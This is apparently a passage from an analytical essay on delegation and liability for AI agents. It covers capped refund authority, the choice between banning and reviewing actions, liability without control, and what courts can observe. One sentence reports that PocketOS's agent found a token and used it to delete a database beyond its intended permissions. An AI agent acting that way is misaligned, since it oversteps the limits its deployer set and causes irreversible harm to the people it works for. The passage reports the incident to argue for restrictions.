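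In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a more autonomous system is one that can handle more situations, and it costs the manufacturer 20 more to develop. A deployer that switches off approval prompts also makes its agent more autonomous, but it spends nothing and the agent becomes no more skilled. The model therefore supports investing in better systems but does not justify removing the checks on an existing one.

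### Limiting the agent's options

A manager who can't influence an employee by paying for good results can instead decide in advance which choices the employee may make. The economist Bengt Holmström developed this idea into a theory of delegation in the 1970s and 1980s. In the standard version, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent according to its choices, so it selects a set of permitted actions and lets the agent pick among them. This is similar to deciding which actions an AI agent may take.

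Suppose customers deserve refunds of anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows what each customer deserves but wants to give $20 more. The company dislikes errors in either direction, and an error twice as large is four times as bad. Its best policy is a cap of $80:

| Policy | What happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | every refund is $20 too high | 400 |
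| Cap of $80 | small refunds are too high and the largest are too low | about 293 |
| Fixed refund of $50 | the agent's knowledge goes to waste | about 833 |

The cap affects customers who deserve more than $60, because the agent would otherwise give them more than $80. These customers deserve $80 on average, so the company would underpay them overall with a lower cap and overpay them with a higher one. In general, the cap should be the maximum deserved amount minus the agent's bias. An agent should have more freedom the more closely its aims match the company's, so one that overpaid by only $5 should have a cap of $95.

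Delegation theory suits AI agents partly because an agent has no use for a bonus. Developers train models with rewards, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to writing an incomplete contract. The designer can't specify the right reward for every situation, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is trying to achieve. Software can also enforce a limit directly, whereas a human employee may ignore one.

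The theory fits less well when the agent's errors are unpredictable. In the refund example, the company knows which way the agent errs and by how much, but an agent that hallucinates may pay far too much to one customer and nothing to the next. A cap corrects only the overpayments. The theory also assumes that the principal controls which actions the agent can take. PocketOS's agent found a token that let it delete a database, so it could do more than the company had intended.

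A deployer can often choose between banning an action and having someone review it. Banning is better when the action is worth less than the cost of reviewing it plus the expected harm that gets past the reviewer. If v is the value of the action and r the cost of a review, this means

v < r + p(1 − d)H

where p, d and H are the chance of harm, the catch rate and the size of the loss, as in the exposure formula. For the insurer's riskiest tenth of actions, the threshold is $16 each when reviewers catch 60% of the harm, but about $32 when they catch only 13.6%. Poor review thus strengthens the case for a ban, and so does a loss that is large or impossible to undo.

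Review is more useful when the right choice depends on facts that nobody can write into a rule, such as which department needs a particular medical file. A firm can also combine the methods. The refund agent could pay up to $80 by itself and escalate anything larger to a person, who could pay the full amount to customers who deserve more.

### Liability without control

Some critics argue that liability doesn't deter harm if the liable party can't prevent it. Suppose a clinic faces an expected $50,000 a year in claims over an AI's bad advice, and it can't change how often the advice is wrong or catch the errors. It expects to pay the same amount whether or not it is careful, so the liability gives it no reason to take care.

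The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, makes a version of this argument in model legislation. It objects that developers of the most advanced models routinely use contracts to shift liability to deployers, who have limited ability to test the models or make them safe. The bill would treat the models as products and their developers as manufacturers. But deployers control an agent's tools and permissions, so the argument applies best to harm that comes from the model itself.

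The clinic can also stop using the AI or buy a better one. Its liability could then put pressure on the developer, but only if the clinic can tell which systems are safer. De Chiara and colleagues' results support the critics when the developer's investment is hidden, because expert liability then doesn't improve accuracy, but they support the opposite conclusion when accuracy is visible. Liability without control can therefore still deter if the liable party has information and alternatives.

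The law already ties liability to control in some situations. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when it should have. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal regimes impose liability for actions that a party could neither foresee nor control. They also doubt whether users will be able to limit agents reliably as the instructions they give become more general, such as "go make $1 million".

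Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that holding people liable will not be enough, even when courts can identify them. An agent makes too many decisions for its user to predict, and watching them all would cost more than the agent is worth. The user may also be unable to pay damages. The paper proposes that AI agents run a new kind of company that holds its own assets and can be sued. An agent that needs those assets for its goals would then have a reason to avoid causing harm.

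The proposal depends on agents having stable goals and responding to the threat of losing money. It also doesn't solve Chen and Hua's problem, because an AI-run company with $100,000 would lose little more in a billion-dollar disaster than in a $100,000 accident. A user who can't watch every decision can still withhold the tools needed for the most dangerous ones, so high monitoring costs are also a reason to restrict agents.

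Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the harm its activity causes, whether or not it was at fault. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue argues against applying enterprise liability to AI financial advice, because the remaining risk is that markets fall, which the adviser cannot control and which affects many clients at once.

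### What a court can observe

In these models, liability gives firms the right incentives only if courts can find out what happened. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule that makes the expert liable unless they checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. This rule encourages checking, but sometimes too much, because the expert may check only to avoid liability. If the court can see that a check took place but not what it found, an expert with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway. An approval log has a similar weakness, because it can show that someone clicked "approve" but not that they read what they were approving.

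Courts would also struggle to judge whether a manufacturer was negligent in providing too little autonomy. Obidzinski and Oytana observe that the court would have to set a minimum level, which is hard to define and could affect innovation. This is one reason they compare ways of sharing strict liability. A court may find it easier to decide whether a particular limit, such as a cap on payments, was missing than whether a system was autonomous enough.

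Medical cases can be harder still, because patients also influence the outcome. Suppose an AI prescribes a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke. The AI may have chosen too low a dose, the patient may have skipped tablets, or the disease may have progressed despite good treatment. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that strong liability for the AI's errors works well if the medical record can separate these causes. If it can't, the best outcome may be unattainable, because the payments that deter the AI's errors also insure the patient against the results of skipping tablets.

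Chan adds that developers can design the record as well as the treatment advice, a practice he calls "algorithmic defensive design". For example, an AI could ask every patient to confirm that they understand a long list of warnings. The answers would help the developer in court even if the questions made no patient safer. A deployer or regulator that wants liability to improve care therefore cannot let the developer alone decide what the system records, since those records may be used against the developer.

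Liability can even discourage a developer from adding limits. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, discusses a "perfection tax" that arises if courts treat a safety feature as defective whenever it fails to do what its developer intended. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks 999 of every 1,000 fraudulent payments. The developer could be strictly liable for the one that gets through, while a rival with no filter would not face liability on that ground. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expect after an adequate warning. Under that test, the filter's occasional failure would not automatically count as a defect, so the developer would have less reason to leave the filter out.
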